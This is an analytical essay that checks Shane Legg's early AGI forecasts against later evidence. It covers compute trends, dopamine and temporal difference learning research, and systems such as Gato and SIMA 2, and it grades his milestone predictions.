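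Legg's third step therefore looks too confident. He wrote that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" in making AGI possible. For the methods that later produced capable AI, it was still the issue in 2009, since nobody could run a computation for 800 years. Computer power may have stopped being an absolute barrier in the 2020s, but we can't know that until someone builds AGI and we learn how much compute it needed.

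Better algorithms have reduced the need for compute, as Legg expected. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, about an eleventh of Llama's chip-hours. Epoch AI attributes this to improvements such as a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. But the most effective of these improvements work best at large scale, so a laboratory with little compute would have gained less from them and might not have discovered how good they were. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Hardware and algorithms have therefore turned out to be more closely linked than the question of which one is "the issue" implies.

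AI companies act as if they need more computing power. ITPro reports Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that hardware serves customers and isn't used for research, so the spending doesn't prove that compute limits progress towards AGI, but it would be odd if the industry lacked only the right algorithm.

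Legg said that growth in computer power would remain important, and he gave the right reasons. His fourth step, on searching for algorithms and tolerating inefficient ones, has held up better than his claim that hardware was more or less settled.

### Why a hardware curve doesn't give a date

Even a perfect forecast of computer speed would not be enough to predict when AGI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in 2021 to forecasts that compare computers with brains. He argued that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building intelligent machines, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power has a usable graph. AGI becomes possible when that power reaches the amount required, but nobody can plot how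 the requirement falls as knowledge grows.

Yudkowsky did not think the brain's computing power could be used to predict when AGI would arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a machine with 20 watts. He thought matching the brain's calculations per second was just as useless for prediction, because a machine would use its calculations so differently.

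One of Legg's own figures supports the objection. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^13 calculations per second, which is the speed of Legg's PC with two graphics cards. If Moravec was right, some gamers in 2009 already owned enough hardware to run a human mind, but nobody knew how to write the program. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated 2×10^16, which is 2,000 times higher. Supercomputers would take 12 years to become 2,000 times faster at the 87% annual growth of the years up to 2009, and 28 years at the pace since 2020.

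Legg's 90% region covers only 19 years, so the choice between two published estimates of the brain's computing power could shift the date by more than half that span. Legg didn't choose between them in his post. To convey how large 10^20 is, he compared it to the number of neurons in all human brains and grains of sand on all beaches, but neither comparison indicates how much computing power AGI needs.

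The best reply is that an unknown requirement can still be given a probability distribution. Yudkowsky's main target was Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra found fairly steady trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, then took a weighted average of five guesses at what AGI would require, such as the computing capacity of a brain. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions the report explicitly did not make, including how directly its compute estimates translate into dates. On this view, the estimates are one input to a judgement about timing, and a wide range based on the most measurable part of the problem is better than no range.

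This reply justifies using hardware trends, but it doesn't make them precise. Cotra's median was about 2050, more than twenty years after the median implied by Legg's blog figures, although both expected computing power to keep growing quickly. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues, in reply to the Astral Codex Ten essay, that the compute required for AGI is the hard part to estimate, which is close to what Yudkowsky had said.

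The objection applies only partly to Legg, because he didn't take his date directly from the hardware graph. He used the graph to argue that hardware wouldn't limit AGI, and left the timing to depend on algorithms. The graph can therefore support the early end of his range, by making AGI in the 2020s physically plausible, but it gives no reason to favour 2025 over 2035 or 2045. A forecaster who took seriously the uncertainty about how much computing power AGI requires would have drawn a curve more like the one behind Legg's LessWrong answers than the narrow one on his blog.

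## Checking the argument from the brain

Legg's hardware argument left the timing of AGI dependent on algorithms, and he looked to the brain for clues about them. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he called the brain "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". As he described it, the brain builds layered abstractions for perception and action. Low layers might handle brief details such as edges and muscle movements, while higher layers handle longer-lasting things such as objects and plans. Underneath, a reinforcement learning system uses rewards and punishments to learn which actions to take.

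Legg thought neuroscientists already understood the reward system fairly well. He was much less sure about the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he expected to be "the really tough nut to crack". His argument only required neuroscience to supply an outline of the brain's design and the details of reward learning, because he expected machine-learning researchers to invent something that could do the cortex's job.

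### How findings about the brain narrow the search

A reader who had read a fair number of neuroscience papers commented on the post that none seemed distinctly relevant to AGI, and asked for examples. Legg replied that many people had told him over the years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He argued that it can be an important part of a working AGI design because the brain uses it.

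He gave two more hints of this kind. The brain switches between model-free learning, which relies on how well past actions turned out, and model-based learning, which uses an internal model of the world to predict where an action would lead. It also generates internal rewards for cues that carry useful information. As such hints accumulate, Legg wrote, the space known to contain a working design "contracts exponentially".

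If each finding independently rules out half of the remaining designs, ten findings leave about one design in a thousand, and twenty leave about one in a million. Legg listed half a dozen findings about the reward system in his post, and said that even a brief outline of everything relevant would fill a 20-page paper.

The brain does show that a design with these features can work, so the hints are useful. But they aren't enough to predict a date, because nobody knows how large the space of possible designs was to begin with. If a designer has to answer a thousand yes-or-no questions, twenty answers leave 980. The findings also overlap, so each new one probably rules out less than half of the remaining designs. And they narrow the search only among designs that resemble the brain. A method that no brain uses might still work, and someone following Legg's hints would be less likely to try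 it.

### Temporal difference learning and dopamine

Legg's first example of a hint was temporal difference learning, a method of predicting reward by correcting each prediction with the one that follows it. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace it to the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who introduced it in the 1980s. Sutton and Barto built on the Rescorla-Wagner model, a theory of animal conditioning from 1972 in which surprise drives learning, and extended it to events that unfold over time. The method calculates an error at every step:

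δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the current situation, or state, which means all the reward the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. When the learner moves to the next state, s′, it receives a reward r (often zero) and looks up that state's value, V(s′). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. The error δ is positive if things turned out better than expected and negative if they turned out worse. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to V(s), and that fraction is called the learning rate.

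Suppose a mouse hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets juice worth 10 units. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Trial | Error when the light follows the tone | New value of the tone | Error when the juice arrives | New value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many trials | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

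On the second trial, the error when the light appears is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and half of that is added to the tone's value. No juice directly follows the tone, but the tone gains value because the light already has value. This is how the prediction spreads backwards from the reward to earlier events.

After many trials the juice no longer produces an error, but the tone does. If the tone comes at random moments, the state before it has a value near 0, so the error at the tone is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. If the juice then does not arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

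In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported almost the same pattern in macaque neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers already associated with reward and learning. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. These neurons did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. This led to the hypothesis that dopamine carries the error δ to the parts of the brain that learn from it.

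Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if an older one already predicts the reward. When Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, the rats learned about the new cue as well.

Dayan, one of this theory's founders, was Legg's supervisor at the Gatsby Unit when Legg wrote the post. Legg was therefore well informed about the theory, but some of the experts he consulted were probably committed to it.

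### Actor-critic, Q-learning or Sarsa

Legg wrote that there was evidence for three versions of temporal difference learning in the brain, and that the picture "should clear up in the next year or so". The versions differ in what they assign values to:

- **Actor-critic** has two parts. The critic learns the values of states with the formula above. The actor stores a preference for each action and uses the critic's error to strengthen or weaken it.
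- **Sarsa** learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Its error is r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where a′ is the action the learner actually takes next. The name spells out the sequence of state, action, reward, state, action.
- **Q-learning** also learns values for actions, but its error is r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). The term with "max" is the value of the best action available next, even if the learner takes a different one.

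These methods predict different dopamine signals when an animal has a choice. Suppose a rat unexpectedly reaches a fork where it has learned that going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 2. It goes left three times out of four, but this time it is about to go right. With γ at 0.9 and no reward expected beforehand, the error on reaching the fork is 9 under Q-learning and 1.8 under Sarsa. For the critic, the fork is worth 8, the average of the two values weighted by how often the rat goes each way, so the error is 7.2.

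In *Which Temporal Difference learning algorithm best reproduces dopamine activity*, Bellot, Khamassi and colleagues (2013) described these differences and noted that recordings made during choices had led to contradictory interpretations. This was more than two years after Legg's "year or so" had ended.

The evidence is still mixed, as *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* notes. In that study, mice had to adapt when the rule of a task changed, and their dopamine signals clearly fitted Sarsa better than Q-learning. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* instead favours off-policy learning, the family that includes Q-learning. The striatum is a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine signals and helps to select actions. Other regions also influence behaviour, so if the striatum valued states according to what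 the animal actually did, it would learn the wrong values for its own choices.

Some evidence also supports actor-critic. In simulations reported in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, it outperformed both alternatives and needed fewer neurons, although the brain doesn't necessarily use an efficient method. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, a brain-imaging study, reports separate prediction errors for the values of states and actions. It calls the precise form of the brain's algorithm or algorithms "a major open question".

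Legg's prediction was therefore wrong, by more than fifteen years so far. He may also have been wrong to expect the brain to use only one of the three methods, since it could use different ones in different places. The mistake had little effect on AI, because engineers could try all three on a computer without knowing which the brain used.

### Did neuroscientists understand reward learning within ten years?

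Legg wrote that when he asked leading experts whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the human brain within ten years, they said yes and added that they already had a pretty good idea how it worked. In Wood's report of Legg's Halloween talk, the question was whether this would happen before 2020, and the typical reply was that it would happen well before then. Legg adopted the experts' prediction in his scenario for the early 2020s, which assumed that researchers would understand the brain's reward learning fairly well.

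In his slides, Legg gave a good reason for optimism: researchers could now switch parts of the reward system on and off in genetically modified mice. Such experiments became very productive, but they have not settled how reward learning works. Two recent mouse studies show how strong the evidence for the standard theory is and where the theory has problems.

In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that calculates the error. They first replaced natural rewards with light that activated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. One smell was followed by this stimulation on 75% of trials, and another was followed by nothing. Dopamine in the five mice gradually developed the expected pattern. It rose at the first smell, dipped when the stimulation did not come, and responded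 less to stimulation that the smell had predicted. Three control mice showed no such pattern. The rise and the dip were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water.

The more impressive result came from untrained mice. Campbell and colleagues activated D1 neurons, cells in the nucleus accumbens whose activity behaves like the value V, in seven patterns that included steady pulses and ramps. Dopamine rose when the activity began and dipped when it stopped. A simple model explained 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it. The model adds the latest input and subtracts the input from just before, much as the formula compares V(s′) with V(s). It fitted worse without this subtraction, and more complicated versions did no better.

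The circuit also yielded an estimate of γ. A reward one second away counted about 53% as much as an immediate one. An earlier estimate from mice performing a task was similar, at 56%, but another study had found about 90%. In a separate test with natural rewards, silencing the nucleus accumbens increased the dopamine response to predicted rewards but not to unpredicted ones, as expected if that region supplies the prediction.

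This is good evidence that the brain contains machinery for calculating a temporal difference error, but weaker evidence about how animals learn in ordinary life. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), the neuroscientist Kauê Costa points out that the experimenters measured facial movements, and that a change in the animals' choices would have been more convincing. The mice were also awake, so other brain regions could have contributed.

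In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested a different part of the theory, how much an animal learns from each reward. They trained two groups of 19 thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a brief tone. In an hour each day, one group had 50 trials about 60 seconds apart, and the other had 6 trials about 600 seconds apart.

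Mice with the short wait needed an average of 94 trials before they reliably licked in response to the tone, while those with the long wait needed 8.8. Both groups therefore learned after about an hour and a half of training, even though the short-wait group had received roughly ten times as many rewards. The dopamine response to the tone also took about a tenth as many trials to appear in the long-wait group, 3.6 instead of 36.

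Ordinary temporal difference learning doesn't predict this. In the example with the tone, the light and the juice, each trial changes the values by half of the error, no matter how long the mouse waits for the next trial. Under this formula, making rewards ten times rarer doesn't make the mouse learn ten times as much from each one.

Burke and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Mice that got only six trials a day but waited 60 seconds between them still learned slowly, so the number of rewards per day did not explain the difference in learning speed. Leaving mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their six trials was not enough to make them learn quickly either. The rule has limits, though. Mice that waited an hour between trials needed 3.6 trials to learn, while strict proportionality predicts 1.3.

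The researchers favour a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), in which an animal looks back from each reward and learns which cues tend to come before it. Each reward's effect grows in proportion to the time between rewards. ANCCR fitted the mice's behaviour far better than the best ordinary temporal difference model. Its advantage was much smaller, about 16 to 1 in relative statistical weight, over a temporal difference model whose learning rate the researchers had adjusted for the time between rewards. The adjusted model still predicted slower learning with longer waits and did not match the strength of the dopamine response.

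The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Campbell and colleagues studied how the brain calculates an error from one moment to the next, while Burke and colleagues studied how much it learns from each reward. A brain could calculate temporal difference errors and also learn more from rare rewards. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR and co-wrote the Burke study, told Mesa that the circuit findings don't "totally rule out" his model, which also compares the current state with the previous one. Both teams tested theories they had helped develop, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

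The disagreement goes beyond these two studies. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) discusses an experiment by Qian, Burrell and colleagues that supports the standard theory against recent challenges, provided the model accounts for what the animal believes is happening. But Costa, Shimbo and colleagues found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) that dopamine in rats also followed errors in predicting cues with no reward value. According to Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior*, a 2026 study in mice found another dopamine signal, separate from reward, for whether the animal is heading towards its goal.

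Much of the argument is about how far researchers can modify the theory before it becomes a different one. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, Namboodiri worries that a flexible enough version could fit any data. Joe Paton, another neuroscientist, replies that disproving one version doesn't disprove the whole class of models. Both points seem right, and together they explain why the question is taking so long to settle.

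By Legg's deadline, the end of 2019, neuroscientists did not have the understanding his experts had predicted, and they still don't. Dudhabhate and Costa say the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also expect researchers to either significantly improve the temporal difference framework or abandon it. The experts' 2009 outline has therefore held up much better than their forecast of when they would fill in the details.

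### A substitute for the cortex

Legg was more cautious about the cortex, and more accurate. He suspected that neuroscientists who studied it would not be of much use to AGI research for the next five years, "and probably longer". He expected much more detailed maps of its wiring but thought the maps alone would explain little. Researchers had limited means of observing the cortex at work, and he thought they would struggle to interpret its activity even if the recordings improved.

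The biggest advance in AI over those five years was probably the success of deep convolutional networks at recognising images in 2012. Their design is partly based on the visual cortex, but on findings from around 1960, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells that respond to edges in a small part of the visual field. It is hard to name an important AI method from 2010 to 2014 that came from a new discovery about the cortex. Legg's prediction was therefore right, though not especially daring.

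He took more of a risk by guessing what would do the cortex's job. Within ten years, he thought, machine learning would produce "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to fill the role of the cortex in an AGI. Such a model has layers of increasing abstraction, handles sequences, and can generate data like the data it has learned from. He named four lines of research that might lead to one:

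- **Deep belief networks** are stacks of simple neural networks that researchers train one layer at a time, so that each layer learns the patterns in the output of the layer below.
- **Temporal graphical models** represent the variables in a changing situation as a network of probabilities, showing how each depends on the others and on what came before.
- **Liquid computation** feeds a signal into a fixed, randomly connected network with feedback loops, and trains only the output layer that reads the resulting activity.
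- **Slow feature analysis** looks for the aspects of a rapidly changing input that change slowly, such as the identity of an object moving across a camera's view.

Researchers did combine some of these methods with reward learning, much as Legg imagined. For example, *Reinforcement Learning on Slow Features of High-Dimensional Input Streams* used slow features for perception and added simple neural circuits that learned from rewards, one of them with a version of Q-learning.

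But the models that now come closest to Legg's description are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. As it processes each word, a transformer calculates how relevant the other words available to it are and combines information from them accordingly. To build a language model, developers train a transformer to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. They use backpropagation, a method that works backwards from each error to calculate how every connection in the network should change. Researchers already knew this method well when Legg wrote. More data, faster chips and some technical improvements later made it work so well on deep networks that researchers no longer needed to train them one layer at a time.

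Legg was largely right about what the new models would do. A language model generates text, processes it as a sequence, and builds more abstract representations in its later layers. Newer models also handle images and sound. He was wrong about the method, because none of the four approaches he named became the basis of these models. His list ended with "etc.", but if that covers transformers, it covers any method. The idea of training a network on unlabelled data before adapting it to a particular task did survive from deep belief networks.

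He was also somewhat early. His ten years ended in December 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 was among the best language models. It could write fluent paragraphs but often lost track of the subject, so it was hardly a replacement for the cortex. The models of a few years later are much better candidates. Whether they can fill that role "within an AGI" will remain uncertain until someone builds an AGI that uses one.

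Al Fin objected in 2009 that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so AI researchers would have no solid template to copy, and that innovation without one generally takes longer. Researchers did lack a template for the cortex, but they still developed the transformer within eight years. This counts against Al Fin's pessimism and also suggests that the template mattered less than Legg's argument implied.

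### What AI took from the brain

The evidence for Legg's argument is how companies now train their models. They first train a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. This closely resembles the design Legg saw in the brain, with a predictive model in place of the cortex and a reward system that shapes its behaviour. The people who told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI were probably wrong, and he deserves credit for disagreeing with them in 2009.

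It is less clear that AI owes temporal difference learning to neuroscience. The method grew out of psychologists' studies of animal behaviour and was working on computers before anyone connected it with dopamine. According to The Transmitter, computer scientists used it in 1992 to teach a machine backgammon, five years before the macaque paper. The dopamine findings later gave researchers more reason to trust the method.

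Modern training also depends less on temporal differences than on reward learning in general. OpenAI trained the original ChatGPT with PPO, an actor-critic method that usually calculates its corrections from temporal difference errors. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, released in 2025, with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This calculation doesn't use V(s′) or V(s), so a developer can now train a very capable model without the mechanism that Legg considered such a good hint.

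The rival explanation is that scaling up prediction was the decisive step. Developers found that a language model's predictions improved fairly steadily as they increased its size, training data and computing power, and that larger models could do things that smaller ones could not. Legg came close to this idea, since he wanted generative models and expected faster computers to help. But he expected them to help people search for algorithms and run inefficient ones. He did not argue that a fairly simple method would become far more capable just by getting bigger.

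His outline of the brain also didn't mention language. Text turned out to be very useful for training AI because it records so much of what people know and how they reason. A model trained on text doesn't have to learn all of that through its own perception and action, as an animal would.

Scaling seems to explain the timing better. Reinforcement learning works on a language model only if the model sometimes produces a good answer to reward, and learning from text gives it that ability. Reward training came later and has added a great deal, especially in mathematics and programming. Legg's hints pointed to a useful method, but the step that mattered most for the date, large-scale learning from text, came from outside the range of ideas they were supposed to narrow.

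The missed deadlines in neuroscience support this view. If Legg had known in 2009 that researchers would still be arguing about Sarsa and Q-learning in the 2020s, he would have had reason, by his own argument, to expect AGI later. Yet the delay seems to have barely slowed AI.

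## Marking the other predictions that have come due

Legg also predicted what systems would be able to do by certain dates, how the field would grow, and how much people would worry about AI. These predictions are easier to mark than his main forecast because nearly all their deadlines have passed.

The claims below are in Legg's own words where those survive. Each claim's deadline is the last day of the period he named, so "the early 2020s" ends with 2023. A claim counts as met if it was true by its deadline, late if it came true afterwards, and missed if it still hasn't come true. It counts as too vague if careful readers could reasonably disagree about whether it came true. Some verdicts could change under a stricter standard that counted late claims as missed, or a looser one that accepted the loosest sense of Legg's words. Legg gave no probabilities for these claims, so we can't tell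 how confident he was in each.

### A proto-AGI by the end of 2019

On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote that he expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years". It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all "essentially learnt rather than preprogrammed", and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. He wrote of "a system", so one machine had to do all of this by the end of 2019.

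By then AI systems had learnt versions of all four abilities, but separately. Neural networks recognised objects and transcribed speech, GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs, and reinforcement learning agents moved around simulated worlds. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest attempts to combine them. MultiModel, a network from 2017, learnt eight speech, image and text tasks together but didn't control any movement. Some agents used a single network for many Atari games or many 3D mazes, which covered vision and movement but not sound.

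The same paper introduced Gato, the DeepMind system that readers usually compare with Legg's claim. Gato is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers converted text, images, button presses and the forces on robot joints into one sequence, and trained the network to predict the next piece of text or the next action. The same network could then caption a photograph, play an Atari game or stack blocks with a robot arm, depending on what came earlier in the sequence.

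Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks, 596 involving control and 8 made up of text and images. On more than 450 of them, Gato reached over half of the expert score, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of the specialist program that supplied the training examples. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games.

| Condition | Gato, May 2022 | Fulfilled? |
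|---|---|---|
| Vision | Used camera and screen images; captioned photographs | Yes |
| Sound | Had no audio in its training data | No |
| Movement | Controlled simulated bodies and a real robot arm | Yes |
| Language | Could chat, but often gave superficial or false answers | Yes, at a basic level |
| Learnt, not preprogrammed | Learned by imitating recorded examples | Yes |
| One system | Used the same network and parameters for every task | Yes |
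| Simple new problems | Stacked blocks of new shapes; needed extra training for new tasks | Partly |

Gato's ability to solve new problems was limited. It stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as often as a system built only for stacking. But when Reed and colleagues showed it a demonstration in a new environment, without further training, its performance did not improve significantly. They also left four tasks out of the training of a smaller version of Gato, then taught it those tasks from a limited number of examples. Its earlier training helped it swing up a pole and complete a robot assembly task. In an apple-collecting game, that training helped no more than training on similar games alone. In the Atari game Boxing it didn't help, and a network that started from scratch seemed to learn better.

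LessWrong readers have disagreed about whether the prediction came true. After the eight years were up, one asked how close researchers had come, and another replied that rudimentary versions of each ability existed but that nobody seemed to have tried to unify them. After Gato appeared, one reader thought it qualified and was surprisingly close to Legg's date, and guessed that a determined team could have built something similar in 2019. Another thought Gato confirmed the prediction, three years late. A commenter under *gato as the dawn of early agi* was less impressed and considered Gato roughly what past progress had suggested.

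The guess about 2019 is plausible. Gato has fewer parameters than GPT-2, uses a network design from 2017, and took about four days to train on 256 of Google's AI chips. Few teams seem to have been trying to build something like it. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) calls Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for agents that act through a real or simulated body. Almost three years after Gato, *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described it as the agent with the most diverse training in decision-making tasks. But Legg's claim was still false at its deadline, because he predicted that he would see a proto-AGI, not just that someone could have built one.

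The prediction is best marked as late, by a little over two years if Gato counts. A stricter marker would keep waiting, because Gato couldn't process sound and solved few new problems.

SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, comes closer to the full list. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes how the agent's developers, who include Legg, built it on Google's Gemini, which handles text, images, video and sound, and trained it to control virtual characters with a keyboard and mouse. It completes simple tasks in games that were not in its gameplay training. The developers tested it mainly with text and images, so counting hearing among its abilities means relying on what it inherits from Gemini. If SIMA 2 counts and Gato does not, the prediction came true almost six years late.

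Legg allowed eight years for a proto-AGI. It took about 10.4 years if Gato counts as the first, or 14 if SIMA 2 does. If the wait for human-level AGI, counted from the end of 2011, grew by the same proportion, his most likely date would move from the start of 2025 to late 2028 using Gato, or to 2034 using SIMA 2. This is a rough calculation from a single milestone, and the two delays need not be proportional. Still, it suggests that a forecaster who saw the proto-AGI deadline pass had some reason to move the date for human-level AGI back.

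### Learning many games and carrying the understanding across

Legg set no deadline for the milestone he gave LessWrong in June 2011, so we can only judge whether anyone has reached it. A machine had to learn "a really wide range of games" from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) treats strong play within a game and transfer to another as separate achievements. Progress has been much faster on play than on transfer.

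AI's ability to learn different games was modest in 2009. Wood reports from Legg's Halloween talk that MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, could learn noughts and crosses, paper-scissors-rock and simple computer games such as Pac-Man. Its developers were moving on to draughts. Six years later DeepMind published DQN, an agent that learned dozens of Atari games from pixels. This was a big step towards the first part of the milestone, but not the second, because DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate network for each, so nothing learned in one game carried over to the others.

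A person who has played 50 arcade games usually has some idea what to do in the next one, but this kind of transfer remained difficult for AI for years. Luo and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 in which an Atari agent could fail when the same game switched to another mode. In 2022 a team trained one model on 41 Atari games, then fine-tuned it on five others before testing it on them. Gato's result on Boxing fits this pattern.

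Part of the problem was that each game had its own controls. The agent in *Game-TARS* (2025) plays every game by moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys, so nobody has to write new software to connect it to each game. SIMA 2 also plays this way, seeing only the picture on the screen.

SIMA 2 gives some of the best evidence for transfer. Its developers trained it in ten environments, seven of them commercial games, and tested it in two games excluded from its gameplay training. In Minecraft, it completed at least one task in 26 of 50 categories. In ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024, it found campfires and used unfamiliar menus. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than its predecessor's in both games.

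Gemini had already learned a lot about Minecraft from its general training, so ASKA is the cleaner test. But general knowledge alone was not enough for Gemini to play well. Without training on gameplay, two versions of Gemini succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks across the ten training environments.

To compare SIMA 2 with people, its developers recruited players who were new to both games. These players succeeded on about 19% of their first attempts at selected tasks in Minecraft and about 32% in ASKA. The developers conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human beginner. But they counted only first attempts, because people learn the mechanics of a new game within two or three tasks. The comparison therefore leaves out much of what Legg meant by understanding, which should help a player improve quickly.

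SIMA 2 can improve by itself in a new game. In ASKA, Gemini scored the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the results. After several rounds, it scored above 50, the threshold for success, across a fixed set of tasks. This is impressive, but Gemini's scores were used both to train the agent and to measure its progress, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Other projects cover far more games. *NitroGen* (2026) trained an agent on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In unseen games, the agent's task success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch (a rise from 20% to about 30%, for example). Its training therefore helps in new games, but the agent learns short-term reactions and doesn't follow instructions in language.

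Models seem to transfer mostly the ability to use the controls from one game to another. Luo and colleagues describe a study that compared 120 combinations of training data and model size. Early in training, models improved across many games, apparently because they were learning how to operate a game. Later gains were confined to the games in the training data and similar ones. Another study trained a small model on two or three browser games and tested it on two new ones. The model completed the first task in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, well ahead of the alternatives, but no method completed the second.

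Other systems focus on working out unfamiliar rules. Twin, which Luo and colleagues describe, builds a simulation of a new game, checks it against what has already happened in play, and then searches the simulation for good moves. The ARC-AGI-3 test presents large language models with a similar challenge. It puts them in new games without instructions, so they have to discover both the goal and how to reach it.

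Speed is a serious weakness of these models. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on four sets of games fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the games kept running while the model was thinking. Four agents using Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss, in about 27 hours, but they controlled their characters by writing programs for a software library rather than through what Legg called "perceptual stream input and output".

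Researchers have therefore demonstrated play across a wide range of games, play from raw images, and the discovery of new rules, but mostly in different systems, so the milestone is only partly reached. A more lenient marker could say SIMA 2 reached it in December 2025. The LessWrong question allowed five years from the milestone, so human-level AI would then be due by December 2030. That is compatible with AGI in 2028 but doesn't specifically support that date.

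### The 2010s according to "The Teenies"

Legg hoped the predictions in *The Teenies* would be specific enough for him to check in 2020. Its main claims about AI, apart from those about hardware and the brain, were these:

| Claim for the 2010s | Evidence by the end of 2019 | Verdict | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| More groups start AGI projects, "particularly from 2015 onwards" | OpenAI launched in December 2015 with AGI as its aim | Met | Harsher: too vague without a count of projects |
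| The groups become "increasingly mainstream, serious and well funded" | Google bought DeepMind; Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI | Met | A harsher marker would probably agree |
| Some produce "small AGIs", nowhere near human level | AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one method | Too vague | Kinder: met. Harsher: missed |
| Machine learning grows but "mostly won't be publically seen" | Much of it ran inside search, advertising and recommendations | Met, narrowly | Harsher: missed, because of voice assistants and AlphaGo |
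| Concern about AI becomes "less fringe" but not mainstream | Safety research grew; most governments paid it little attention | Met | Harsher: missed, because famous scientists had warned the public |

The first two predictions look obvious now, but they didn't in 2010. A commenter, Kevembuangga, said they sounded more like a wish. Under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg had written that most AGI researchers he knew didn't mention AGI in their papers because they feared colleagues would think they were cranks. Legg's former supervisor, Hutter, wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that most AI researchers avoided discussing intelligence.

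Legg also helped to make these predictions come true. In his reply to Kevembuangga he said that he and a few colleagues were looking for funding, and before the end of the year he had co-founded DeepMind. His involvement makes the predictions less impressive as forecasts of other people's behaviour, although he could hardly have arranged OpenAI's launch or Microsoft's investment.

His claim about small AGIs was vague enough to be hard to prove wrong. AlphaZero learned three board games but needed a separate network for each, so readers could disagree about whether it was a small AGI or three narrow programs. His 2011 prediction of a proto-AGI had the same deadline, but he listed the abilities it would need, so we can say that the prediction failed.

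The claim that machine learning would stay mostly out of sight seems to conflict with what Legg told Despres, that demand for machine-learning skills would become noticeable in the mainstream around the middle of the decade. Both can be true if employers noticed the shortage of experts while most users didn't notice the software. By 2016 technology companies were competing openly for these experts, so the prediction about demand came true. Legg also told Despres to expect an AI boom around 2020. If the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 started the boom, his date was about two years early, which is close enough to count as correct.

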